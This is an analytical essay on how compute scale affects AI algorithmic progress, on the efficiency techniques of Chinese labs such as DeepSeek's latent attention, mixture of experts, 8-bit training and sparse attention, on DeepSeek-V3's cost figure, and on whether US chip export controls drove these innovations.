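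An advantage in pretraining also carries over to reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that models with a lower pretraining loss perform better after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and that models pretrained on more tokens improve faster. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, notes that the larger of Khatri and colleagues' two main models matched the smaller with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. That comparison excludes the compute used to pretrain the larger model. Still, a lab with enough compute to pretrain the larger model gets more from the same amount of reinforcement learning, so it benefits more from the same published recipe.

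Better data may reduce the gain from better methods. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public training methods and datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025, with budgets of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Newer data alone gave a 12-fold gain, and newer methods alone gave a 3.7-fold gain. Together they gave only about a 15-fold gain, again well short of the roughly 44-fold gain expected if the two multiplied.

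Patel and Han think that the gains from better data may shrink as models get larger. A small model can't retain much, so it benefits from carefully chosen text, but a large one can learn from almost anything. Strict selection also leaves so little text that a large model has to read it dozens of times. Forethought cites research in which filtering helped at low compute but did harm when compute was high enough. That would make *a* negative, and data selection would favour followers. Patel and Han suspect that improvements in model design favour those with more compute, since many of them keep very large training runs from failing. They didn't test either idea at large scale. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI also considers it possible that most of the measured progress comes from data quality.

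There is no good estimate of the gain from longer reasoning, and no study has measured it at several scales. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though answers cost much more to produce. Forethought thinks the gain probably grows with scale, because a model has to solve a problem occasionally before reinforcement learning can strengthen what worked. Reinforcement learning may therefore favour the leader more than pretraining techniques do, but the evidence on reinforcement learning is much weaker.

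### Why such techniques are harder to find than to copy

A scale-dependent technique can look like a failure in a small test. Suppose its gain grows as compute to the power of 0.3, and it breaks even at some level of compute. At a tenth of the break-even level, its gain is about a half, so it seems to double the compute needed for training. At a thousand times the break-even level, its gain is about 8. A lab that tests only at the lower level will probably drop the idea.

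Mixture of experts helps more when there is more compute. Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 models for *Slicing and Dicing* and found that the design never beat dense models at 10 or 20 million active parameters, but that even poor versions of it often did at 50 million or more. The small models also did better with 5 to 20 times as much data, which suggests that total compute matters more than size. Small test models misled even OpenAI, and were part of the reason its 2020 rule for dividing compute was inaccurate.

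Josephson (2025), one of Sanderson's co-authors, argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that this gives labs with more compute a large advantage in research, and that export controls will slow the discovery of major techniques. Josephson also reports an objection from the researcher Tom Davidson, who argues that labs can extrapolate trends from several small experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though very few labs can run experiments at the frontier.

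Several of the studies above support Davidson. Gundlach and colleagues measured the Transformer's steeper curve in three days on eight V100s, chips that Nvidia launched in 2017. Even if all 300 of Ant Group's test models had used the largest budget, lab B's 2,000 H800s could have trained them in about two days. Khatri and colleagues' programme would have taken lab B roughly three weeks, allowing for the slower chips. Mixture of experts starts to help at 50 million parameters, a tiny model for any commercial lab.

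These researchers knew what to look for, however. Someone with a hundred untested ideas has to decide which deserve a series of larger runs. A small exponent is also hard to detect. At a = 0.1, ten times as much compute raises the gain by only 26%, which poorly chosen settings can easily hide. Extrapolation is less reliable in reinforcement learning. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that fitted curves gave good predictions of mathematics scores at up to about twice the compute used to fit them, but worse predictions in coding and planning. The ceiling usually shows only late in training, at a point most labs with little compute can't reach.

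Josephson replied to Davidson that the leading labs' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. Lab B has enough compute for some experiments of that size, and lab A has enough for eight times as many. Barnett found that new methods take more and more compute to develop, which suggests that this advantage will grow.

More compute also makes good techniques easier to recognise. Forethought points out that even a badly built Transformer would now beat an LSTM by a wide margin. If that is generally true, a leader needs less skill to spot a scale-dependent technique, and a follower will find it too once its own training runs are large enough, so keeping the technique secret only delays the follower.

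A lab that adopts a published technique doesn't have to repeat the search that found it. To adopt the Chinchilla rule, for example, a lab only had to train a smaller model on more text. With a full recipe, such as the one Khatri and colleagues published, the lab's own test of the technique is also more likely to succeed than the original tests were, because the lab knows at what scale the technique starts to help.

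The follower still gets a smaller gain than the leader. Suppose lab A invents the technique with a = 0.3 that would triple lab B's effective compute. While lab A keeps it secret, lab A has 45 units of effective compute and lab B has 1. Once lab A publishes it, lab B has 3 units and the ratio falls from 45 to 15. Lab B is much better off than if the technique had stayed secret, but further behind than if nobody had invented it, when the ratio would have been 8.

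## What the Chinese labs' efficiency techniques do and save

A chip running a language model spends time doing arithmetic, fetching numbers from memory and waiting for data from other chips. A technique that reduces one of these may do nothing for the others. DeepSeek combined the best-known Chinese techniques in V3, which it released in December 2024 and then used as the base for R1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes these techniques in unusual detail.

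### Storing less about each token

In attention, a model computes a key and a value for every token, both of them lists of numbers. It uses the key to calculate how relevant the token is to later tokens, and the value holds the information they take from it. The model does this in many parallel "heads", each with its own keys and values. It keeps them all in a cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. The cache grows with the length of the text, and the chips have to read it for every token they generate.

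V3 has 61 layers with 128 heads each, and a key or a value is 128 numbers long. For each token, ordinary attention would store in every layer

2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers

V3 uses multi-head latent attention instead. It stores 512 numbers, from which it works out the keys and values for all the heads, and 64 more that encode the token's position. That makes 576, or 57 times fewer. At two bytes a number, the cache for a text of 128,000 tokens, the longest that V3 accepts, shrinks from 512 gigabytes to 9. Without the technique, a single user with a text that long would fill most of the memory of eight H800s.

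The factor of 57 overstates the practical saving, though, because few large models still stored that much. In 2019 a Google researcher proposed that all heads share one key and one value, and in a compromise from 2023, each group of heads shares its own key and value. With eight groups, a common arrangement, a model stores 2,048 numbers per layer, 3.6 times as many as with DeepSeek's method. Sharing can make a model worse, whereas DeepSeek found that latent attention performed about as well as ordinary attention.

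Nearly all of this saving comes in inference, where a smaller cache lets each chip serve more users or handle longer texts. The technique makes little difference to the compute needed for pretraining, because the model then processes whole passages at once and keeps no cache.

### Using a small part of a large model

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion on each token. Each layer after the first three contains 256 small networks, called experts, plus another that processes every token. For each token, the layer scores the 256 experts, sends the token to the eight with the highest scores, and adds their outputs, weighted by the scores.

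Google researchers had built large language models from experts by 2017. DeepSeek uses more experts and makes each one smaller. Choosing 8 experts out of 256 takes the same amount of arithmetic as choosing 2 out of 64 that are four times as large, but it allows about 410 trillion combinations instead of 2,016, which gives each expert more room to specialise.

If too many tokens go to the same few experts, the chips that hold the others sit idle. The usual remedy is a training penalty for uneven use, which can make the model worse at its main task. DeepSeek instead adds an adjustment to each expert's score. After each training step, it lowers the adjustment slightly if the expert received too many tokens and raises it if the expert received too few. The adjustment affects which experts the layer chooses, but not how much their outputs count.

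Mixture of experts saves arithmetic in both training and inference. If Ant Group's curve holds at V3's scale, the gain in training is about 12-fold. But it doesn't save memory. At one byte per parameter, V3 needs 671 gigabytes, more than eight H800s can hold. DeepSeek's smallest unit for generating text had 320 H800s, so the low running cost depends on having many chips and enough users to keep them busy.

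### Smaller numbers and less waiting

Most developers had trained large models with 16-bit numbers. An H800 can multiply 8-bit numbers twice as fast, and they take up half the memory, but 8 bits can represent at most 256 different values. Software therefore rescales the numbers so that the largest just fits. If a whole matrix shares one scaling factor, a single very large number can cause the ordinary ones to be scaled down so far that many round to zero. DeepSeek used a separate factor for each group of 128 intermediate results and each block of 128 by 128 parameters.

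The H800 also adds up the products of 8-bit numbers with only about 14 bits of precision, which caused errors of up to nearly 2% in one of DeepSeek's tests. DeepSeek's software therefore moves the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. In trials on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the loss stayed within 0.25% of that from 16-bit training.

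Chip companies proposed 8-bit formats for training in 2022, and DeepSeek says it was the first to show that they work for an extremely large model. 8-bit arithmetic can run twice as fast as 16-bit, but DeepSeek kept attention and some other sensitive steps at higher precision, so the whole run sped up by less than that. If the converted steps had previously taken 70% of the time and their speed doubled, training would have been about 1.5 times as fast.

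Chips could also lose time waiting for data. DeepSeek spread V3's experts over 64 chips in eight machines, so in every layer each token's data had to travel to its experts and back. The links carried 160 gigabytes a second between chips in the same machine and 50 between machines. Sending the data took about as long as the calculations, so chips that did one after the other would have been idle about half the time.

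DeepSeek's answer, DualPipe, feeds batches of text through the model from both ends, so that a chip can calculate for one batch while data for another are in transit. If calculating and sending each take a second, doing both at once takes one second instead of two. However, DeepSeek had to reserve 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for moving data. That makes the calculations take about 18% longer, so the speedup is at most about 1.7-fold. DeepSeek also sent each token to at most four machines to reduce traffic on the slowest links. DualPipe builds on published schedules such as Chimera, from 2021, which also ran batches in two directions.

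DeepSeek took this further in its next major model, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). New software starts calculating for one small group of experts while data for the next group are still being transferred. It ran inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as a good version without this feature, on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. DeepSeek calculates that one gigabyte per second of link speed is enough for every 6.1 trillion operations per second, and that faster links add little.

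### Looking at less of a long text

With ordinary attention, each new token draws on every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which the company introduced with V3.2 in September 2025, adds a small "indexer" that scores all the earlier tokens. Full attention then covers only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens, according to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka. That is under 2% of a 128,000-token text. The indexer's computation still grows with the square of the length, but each score takes much less arithmetic than full attention would. Researchers at OpenAI had published a form of sparse attention in 2019 that used fixed patterns instead of an indexer to select tokens.

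Sparse attention reduces the computation needed to process long texts and speeds up reinforcement learning, in which models write long attempts at problems. DeepSeek cut its prices by more than half when it released the model, Hugging Face reports. Z.ai adopted sparse attention in GLM-5 and improved on it in GLM-5.2, which runs the indexer in one layer and reuses its selection of tokens in the next three. This cuts the arithmetic per token 2.9-fold when the context is a million tokens long, according to the company's *GLM 5* page. Tencent's Hy4 uses the same method.

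V4 combines two kinds of layer. One merges the cache entries of every 4 tokens into a single entry, then selects the most relevant merged entries (1,024 in V4-Pro, the larger model). The other merges the entries of every 128 tokens and uses all the merged entries. In a million-token text, the first kind selects from 250,000 entries and the second uses about 7,800. Both also use the unmerged entries for the last 128 tokens, since recent words usually matter most.

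On a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic per token as V3.2 and 10% as much cache. On short texts it needs about a third more arithmetic, because it uses 49 billion parameters per token instead of 37 billion. An analyst quoted by Osmonbekov credits Chinese labs with making attention simpler by "an order of magnitude". DeepSeek's figures fit that claim for very long texts, but a user who asks short questions would hardly benefit.

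In September 2026 DeepSeek went further with *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). Many of the model's layers share one cache, stored in 4-bit numbers. The upper half of the model also takes its keys and values from the output of the lower half, so most of a prompt can skip the upper half. This idea comes from YOCO, a 2024 design by researchers at Microsoft and Tsinghua University. The model uses 8 billion parameters per token when it reads and 16 billion when it writes, which suits AI agents because they read far more than they write.

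The cache has shrunk enormously over DeepSeek's generations:

| Model | Cache per token | Cache for a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| V3, if it used ordinary attention | 4.0 million bytes | 4,000 GB |
| DeepSeek's first model | 389,000 bytes | 389 GB |
| V3 | 70,000 bytes | 70 GB |
| V4-Flash | about 3,600 bytes | 3.6 GB |
| V4.1-Flash | 890 bytes | 0.9 GB |

The first and third rows assume two bytes per number, and V3 doesn't accept texts as long as a million tokens. DeepSeek's first model already shared keys and values within groups of attention heads, so V3's real saving over it was about 5.5-fold, much less than the later steps saved.

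### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.4

Moonshot's K3, released in July 2026, avoids a growing cache in most of its layers. These layers use Kimi Delta Attention, in which each head keeps one table of 128 by 128 numbers however long the text is. According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on another model that uses the method, the layer uses a new token's key to look up what the table already holds, compares the result with the token's value, and writes in the difference. Older information gradually fades, at a separate rate for each row.

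The table has 16,384 numbers, as many as ordinary attention with heads of that size would store for 64 tokens. A table of fixed size can't hold every detail of a long book, so K3 still needs some layers that can look up any part of the text. It uses the new method in 69 of its 93 layers and a version of DeepSeek's latent attention in the other 24, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). On very long texts, its cache should therefore be about a quarter as large as it would be with latent attention in every layer.

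Moonshot's earlier report, *Kimi Linear*, presents the method as an extension of Gated DeltaNet, a design by researchers at MIT and Nvidia. The AliceAI team compared the two in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters. Moonshot's version lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 percentage points. This evidence is useful because it comes from outside Moonshot, though the models were much smaller than K3.

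K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them per token, with 16 of its 896 experts active. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports an improvement of about 2.5-fold in "overall scaling efficiency" over the previous model, K2. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* describes this efficiency as how much a model improves for a given amount of training compute. The figure includes gains from better data as well as better methods, so it doesn't show how much the new attention mechanism contributed.

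Part of the gain probably comes from a change that doesn't reduce the compute needed for any step. In K3, each layer draws selectively on the outputs of earlier layers, whereas ordinary models add them all up. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* calls this the one new component that is not an efficiency tweak. But because it lowers the loss, it still lets a lab reach the same performance with less compute.

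GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released on 23 November 2026, runs a group of layers several times for each token, using the same parameters each time. This makes the network deeper without making it larger. Reusing layers saves memory but not arithmetic, because running a layer three times takes three times the work. Google researchers published a Transformer with repeated layers in 2018. Willison (2026) noted in *GLM-5.4* that Inkling 2 Mini, which the American company Thinking Machines released three days before GLM-5.4, runs its middle layers three times.

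Z.ai says that GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, performs like a model with two to three trillion. The evidence for this is thin. According to a Korean news report, 송 (2026), *즈푸 GLM-5.4, 7,500억 파라미터로 2조~3조급 성능 주장…수치는 30B 모델뿐*, the published figures cover only a model with 30 billion parameters.

Chinese labs also adopt improvements that do not change attention or the experts. V4 uses Muon, an optimiser that the American researcher Keller Jordan and others published in 2024 and Moonshot then adapted to large models. DeepSeek took two methods for keeping numbers inside the network under control from work OpenAI published in 2025.

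### How much compute V3 needed

By the formula for training compute, V3 needed

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which came out five months before DeepSeek-V3, used all of its 405 billion parameters on each of its 15.6 trillion training tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is 11 to 12 times as much compute as V3's training used, yet V3 was the stronger model in DeepSeek's tests, especially in code and mathematics.

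The comparison is a poor measure of how efficient Chinese methods are. Nearly all of the difference comes from the number of parameters each model uses per token, which is 405 billion for Llama and 37 billion for the Chinese model, an 11-fold gap. That gap mainly reflects Meta's choice not to use mixture of experts. Google had already announced in February 2024 that Gemini 1.5 used this design, so Llama does not represent American practice well. The five months between the models also explain some of the difference, since Epoch AI's estimate of three-fold progress a year implies a gain of about 1.6-fold over that time.

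The two models also learned from different data. DeepSeek increased the share of mathematics and code, and after pretraining it used outputs from one of its R1 models to teach V3 to reason. Some of V3's advantage therefore comes from better data, which parameter and token counts don't measure. The formula also counts every operation equally, although an H800 can do two 8-bit operations in the time of one 16-bit operation.

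Chip-hours, which avoid that last problem, also differ about 11-fold between the two models. V3's pretraining took 2.664 million H800-hours, which works out to about 343 trillion operations a second per chip, or 35% of the chip's 16-bit peak. Meta got about the same from each H100 with 16-bit numbers, so 8-bit training and DualPipe don't seem to have given DeepSeek more arithmetic per chip than Meta got. They more likely made up for slower links and for all the traffic that a mixture of experts creates.

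Applied to later models, the same formula shows what Chinese labs have done with their savings:

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| *GLM-5* | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
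| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ |

Before reinforcement learning, V4-Flash beats V3.2, an improved version of V3, on most of DeepSeek's tests, though it needed about a quarter less compute than the original V3. V4.1-Flash roughly matches V4-Pro with less than half the compute, which DeepSeek attributes partly to better training data. But DeepSeek also trained V4-Pro with three times V3's compute, much as Amodei predicted when he argued that labs use savings to build better models.

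### The $5.6 million figure

DeepSeek's famous figure for the cost of V3 is a simple sum:

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Later training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

That comes to about 57 days on DeepSeek's 2,048 chips. The $2 is an assumed rental price, not what DeepSeek paid, because it trained V3 on its own cluster. Buying the chips would have cost about $61 million, assuming $30,000 each.

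DeepSeek stated that the $5.6 million figure leaves out earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out staff, failed runs before the final one, and the cost of training the R1 model that V3 learned from. If final runs made up the same share of research compute at DeepSeek as at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, roughly 10% to 23%, DeepSeek's research compute cost between $25 million and $58 million in total. People who compared $5.6 million with an American company's whole research budget were comparing the cost of a final training run with the cost of all research.

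On 8 September 2026, the FBI, the US National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency challenged the figure. They said that DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies had trained on the outputs of American models since 2024, and that this let DeepSeek understate its costs, Osmonbekov reports. China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless".

If the agencies are right, V3 relied on expensive work that somebody else had paid for, and $5.6 million understates the cost of building such a model from scratch. The reported chip-hours could still be right. Thirty-five per cent of peak speed is ordinary for a well-managed training run, and anyone can check the number of parameters in the released model. The number of training tokens is harder to check from outside. If DeepSeek had used twice as many, its chips would have had to run at 70% of their 16-bit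 peak to finish in the stated time. That seems unlikely, though 8-bit arithmetic makes it possible in principle.

### Who can use the savings

Anyone with suitable chips can try these techniques. DeepSeek has released software that lets Nvidia chips exchange data while they calculate, and Moonshot has released code for K3's attention and for distributing work among the model's experts. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 already combines two DeepSeek techniques, latent attention and sparse attention.

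The clearest case of American labs adopting one of these techniques is GRPO, DeepSeek's method for reinforcement learning. It needs less compute than the method it replaced, and Meta's researchers built on it for their Code World Model. Hugging Face reports that Jerry Tworek, a research lead at OpenAI, said GRPO had "in a large way accelerated" reinforcement learning research at most US labs. Tworek was in a good position to know this about OpenAI, but less so about the other labs.

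Some American companies build on a Chinese lab's model instead of reproducing its techniques. Azhar and Petrovic write in the essay published by Huxiu that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, built its Composer-2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor thus gets Moonshot's savings in inference and avoids most of the cost of pretraining.

American labs can also get some of the savings by buying newer chips. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which came after the H100, can apply separate scaling factors to small groups of numbers in hardware. DeepSeek had to do this in software on the H800, and it asked chipmakers to build the feature into future chips. Labs with Blackwell chips get the benefit with less engineering, but export controls keep those chips out of China.

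The leading American labs publish little about their best models, so it is hard to say how much they needed to learn. They clearly had some similar methods. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released for download in August 2025, use mixture of experts and store their experts in roughly 4-bit numbers, as DeepSeek's V4 did the following year. American labs may have had more such methods, as Lin and Heim suspected, but there is no public evidence that they had most of the techniques described here.

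The savings also differ from company to company. DualPipe helps most where chips spend a lot of time waiting for data. If sending data takes as long as calculating, overlapping the two perfectly halves the total time. If faster links cut the sending time to half the calculating time, the overlap saves only a third. A smaller cache saves the most money for the company that serves the most people.

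The savings have not ended the Chinese labs' compute shortage. Moonshot's K3 sold for $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) contrasts this pricing with R1's role as a cheap substitute. Even at that price, demand was so high that Moonshot ran short of compute and temporarily had to stop accepting new subscribers.

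## Whether chip scarcity caused the efficiency innovations

Soon after R1 came out, Brookings wrote that "scarcity fosters innovation" and called China's efficient training methods a "direct result" of US controls. Checking that claim requires knowing what the same labs would have done with as many chips as they could pay for. Suppose a lab that is short of chips triples its training efficiency in two years. The shortage contributed nothing if the lab would have tripled its efficiency anyway, and a factor of 1.5 if it would only have doubled it.

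The evidence is indirect because nobody can observe what would have happened without the chip shortage. It covers when the methods appeared, whether they suit the chips China could buy, whether labs with plenty of chips wanted the same savings, and what the leaders of Chinese labs say.

### When the methods appeared

Nvidia disclosed in August 2022 that it could no longer export the A100 and H100 to China, as *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (2025) recounts, and the general rule followed in October. Most of the research behind the efficiency techniques had begun by then, some of it in China:

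| Aim | Work before the October 2022 rule | Later Chinese work |
|---|---|---|
| Using only part of a model on each token | Google, 2017; Alibaba, 2021 | DeepSeek, January 2024 |
| Calculating with smaller numbers | Chip companies, 2022; Tsinghua University and Zhipu, 2022 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 |
| Shrinking the attention cache | Google, 2019 | DeepSeek, May 2024 |
| Reducing the time chips spend waiting | High-Flyer, 2021; Chimera, 2021 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 |
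| Skipping parts of a long text | OpenAI, 2019 | DeepSeek, September 2025 |

In 2021, Alibaba trained a model with 10 trillion parameters in ten days on only 512 chips. Researchers at Tsinghua and Zhipu (now Z.ai) compressed a model with 130 billion parameters to 4-bit numbers so it could run on four gaming cards. They published the method two days before the October 2022 rule.

When High-Flyer, the hedge fund that later founded DeepSeek, built its cluster of 10,000 A100s in 2021, it could still buy any chip Nvidia made. It chose a cheaper version of the A100 with much slower links between chips and wrote its own software to reduce the delays. Its engineers later reported that the cluster nearly matched the performance of Nvidia's own machines at about half the cost. DeepSeek's communication software for the H800 solved a similar problem three years later. Since High-Flyer started this kind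 of work before the export controls, they can't be the original reason for it.

Chip scarcity may still have prompted DeepSeek to develop older ideas. After the controls began, it turned several of them into methods that worked in a very large model. But DeepSeek and Moonshot both date from 2023, so there is no behaviour from before the controls to compare with. DeepSeek also published its version of mixture of experts less than three months after H800 sales ended in October 2023, so it had probably started that work while it could still buy H800s.

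The depth of the shortage is uncertain too. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. That would be about a million H100s, assuming 1.4 kilowatts for each, including the rest of the server and cooling. More recently, China has caused part of the shortage itself. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* describes the Chinese government encouraging companies to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary" and reportedly planning to cap imports. A lab that saves compute for that reason is responding to scarcity, but not only to US controls.

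### Whether the methods suit the restricted chips

A general shortage of compute makes every way of saving it more valuable, so a technique is better evidence of the export controls' influence if it works around the specific limit they imposed. DeepSeek's communication software for V3 is the usual example, because Nvidia had more than halved the speed of the links between H800 chips in the same machine to comply with the controls.

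The slowest links in V3's training cluster, however, were between machines, and they carried 50 gigabytes a second per chip, the same as in the H100 clusters that Meta used for Llama 3.1. A lab that spread a model's experts over eight H100 machines would have faced much of the same delay. The H800's slower links inside each machine added to the delay, because V3 relies on them to pass data on to the right chip. But DeepSeek created much of the traffic itself by choosing a mixture-of-experts design with many small experts.

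The controls explain DeepSeek's 8-bit training less well. The H800 kept the H100's arithmetic speed, so DeepSeek had no lost arithmetic speed to make up for, and the imprecise addition it had to work around also affects the H100. The controls explain latent attention even less well. It saves memory but requires extra arithmetic, whereas the H20, the main Nvidia chip on sale in China when DeepSeek published the technique, had fast memory and slow arithmetic. Sparse attention suits the H20 better because it cuts arithmetic, but any company that serves users with long documents would want it.

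Tencent used the H20 for its Hunyuan-Large model. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) cite this in *Whack-a-Chip* as evidence that software and modelling techniques can get more out of weaker chips. They attribute this to "broader gains in efficiency in machine learning", which suggests that Tencent benefited from progress across the field. That weakens the case for export controls, but it isn't evidence that the controls caused the progress.

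Chip scarcity has changed what some researchers work on. *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* tested whether discarded mining chips could run AI models, partly to relieve shortages caused by the controls. Few people would try this if they could buy new chips freely. However, this work has little to do with the success of V3 or Kimi K3.

### What labs with plenty of chips did

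American labs pursued many of the same savings. Google developed mixture of experts and shared attention caches, and OpenAI's open models store their experts in about 4 bits per number. The price of a given level of performance also fell quickly without Chinese help. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reports that a million tokens cost $20 in late 2022 and 7 cents two years later, a roughly 280-fold drop. The 7-cent model was Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, made by Google, which has more compute than almost anyone.

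The developer estimates from Mertens and colleagues allow a rough comparison across companies. Their regression coefficients give these efficiencies, measured as how many times as much compute a small developer would need for the same score:

| Developer | Country | Relative efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | China | 2.3 |
| Meta | United States | 4.8 |
| Google | United States | 6.2 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | China | 7.0 |
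| Anthropic | United States | 8.7 |
| OpenAI | United States | 10.5 |
| xAI | United States | 13 |
| 01.AI | China | 23 |
| Microsoft | United States | 60.5 |
| Nvidia | United States | 62 |

If a chip shortage made labs unusually efficient, the Chinese companies should be near the bottom of this table, but they aren't. Nvidia, which makes the chips, is the most efficient company in it.

The estimates are too weak to prove the opposite. The 95% interval for DeepSeek's estimate is roughly 0.6 to 8, so DeepSeek may be no more efficient than a small developer or as efficient as Anthropic. Mertens and colleagues also list V3's training compute as 10^25.8 FLOP, which matches a calculation using all 671 billion parameters instead of the 37 billion that V3 uses per token. That overstates V3's compute 18-fold and makes DeepSeek look less efficient than it was.

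Microsoft's lead probably reflects its small Phi models, which learned partly from text that stronger models had written. The figures exclude the compute for those stronger models. In the separate regression for the larger half of major developers' models, Microsoft's advantage over DeepSeek shrinks from about 26-fold to 1.3-fold. The table does support the more modest claim that companies with plenty of chips also find it worthwhile to make efficient models.

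### What Chinese lab leaders have said

In 2024, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, called the chip embargo the company's main problem. In an interview that July, he also gave two reasons for designing new architectures when most Chinese companies used Meta's. He wanted to get stronger models from limited resources and to prepare for larger models. The first reason fits the argument that scarcity caused the innovations, but a lab with plenty of chips could also have the second.

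FDD (2025), a Washington research institute that favours strict controls, reports that Chinese founders regard export controls as the main limit on their progress, ahead of shortages of money or engineers. FDD's choice of founders to cite suits its position, but Chinese companies that oppose the controls make the same complaint.

Liang's reported views had changed little by 2026. In July, a purported transcript of a four-hour meeting he had held with investors in May appeared online. Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026) summarises his message as being that only a lack of compute keeps China's best labs from catching up. According to Li's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (2026), he put the lag at six to 18 months and attributed it to a shortage of computing power, not talent.

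TechNews' *DeepSeek 創辦人梁文鋒放話華為一年就可擺脫輝達，美中差距只在算力* (2026) adds that DeepSeek had only enough compute for models with around ten billion parameters. This may mean parameters used per token, which would roughly fit V4-Flash's 13 billion but not V4-Pro's 49 billion. It can't mean total parameters, since V3 had 671 billion.

Nobody has confirmed that the transcript is genuine. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, refer to comments "widely attributed" to Liang. They report that DeepSeek suspended its second funding round within days. This suggests the leak mattered to the company, but it doesn't verify the wording. A founder raising money also has a good reason to blame a shortage that money might fix.

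Even if all these statements are accurate, they are mostly about the harm done by scarcity. They are consistent with a lab that works on efficiency because it has to but would still prefer more chips. None of them proves that the lab would have neglected efficiency if it had had more chips.

### Research papers and copied code

The broadest statistical study is by Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Policies Unintentionally Accelerated China's Open AI Ecosystems*. They searched the titles and abstracts of AI papers posted online from 2022 to 2025 for work in six areas:

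- compressing models or making them smaller
- fine-tuning only a few of a model's parameters
- running models more efficiently
- training with less compute
- using less memory
- running models on phones and other small devices

A paper qualified if it linked one of these topics to a shortage of a resource such as compute or memory. Jin and colleagues counted each country's contributions in every quarter and subtracted the American count from the Chinese one. They measured changes in this difference from its level in the third quarter of 2022, the last before the October controls. China's relative emphasis grew afterwards in areas including fine-tuning, efficient inference, compression and small devices. They plot the change by quarter but give no overall figure for its size.

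The measure can rise even if neither country puts more emphasis on efficiency. Suppose each country starts with 100 efficiency contributions out of 1,000. If China's total then doubles while America's stays the same, China will have 200 efficiency contributions and the measure will rise by 100, although efficiency is still a tenth of Chinese research. China's funded AI research did grow sharply relative to America's between 2015 and 2024. Jin and colleagues use counts in their main chart, but a supplement also plots shares, which avoid this problem.

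Each author counts separately, so a paper with ten authors in China adds ten contributions. The measure would also rise if Chinese research teams grew. The confidence intervals are probably too narrow because they treat contributions to the same paper as independent.

The data also cover only three quarters before the controls, too few to tell whether China was already moving towards this kind of research. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and within months researchers everywhere wanted to run and adapt large models on modest hardware. Many of the papers on this came from university groups, most of which would be short of chips in any country. Comparing Chinese papers with American ones removes the worldwide part of this trend, but it doesn't rule out a stronger response in China for reasons other than chip scarcity, such as its large phone industry.

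Jin and colleagues also examined how often people copied, or "forked", projects on the code-sharing site GitHub in the weeks around four US policy events: the CHIPS Act in August 2022, the chip controls of October 2022 and October 2023, and a further revision in December 2024. For projects related to language models, copying rose by 0.143 forks per project per week (one extra fork every seven weeks) in the series they associate with China, and by 0.012 (one every 83 weeks) in the American series.

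They inferred each fork's country from the time of day, counting forks made in hours 0 to 17 as Chinese and later ones as American. GitHub records times in Universal Time, so the "Chinese" period probably runs from 8 a.m. to 2 a.m. in Beijing. It also covers the working day in Europe and India and the morning in New York. Since this period lasts 18 hours and the American one 6, an increase spread evenly around the clock would look three times as large for China as for America. The measured increase was 12 times as large, so the longer period doesn't fully explain the difference, but the additional forks need not have come from China.

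The events Jin and colleagues study are also imperfect tests of chip scarcity. The CHIPS Act mainly subsidised American chipmaking and did not take chips away from Chinese AI labs. ChatGPT appeared less than eight weeks after the October 2022 controls, and DeepSeek released V3 less than four weeks after the December 2024 revision. Either release could have encouraged people to copy code. Comparing against projects unrelated to language models helps account for general changes in GitHub activity, but not for a surge of interest in language models.

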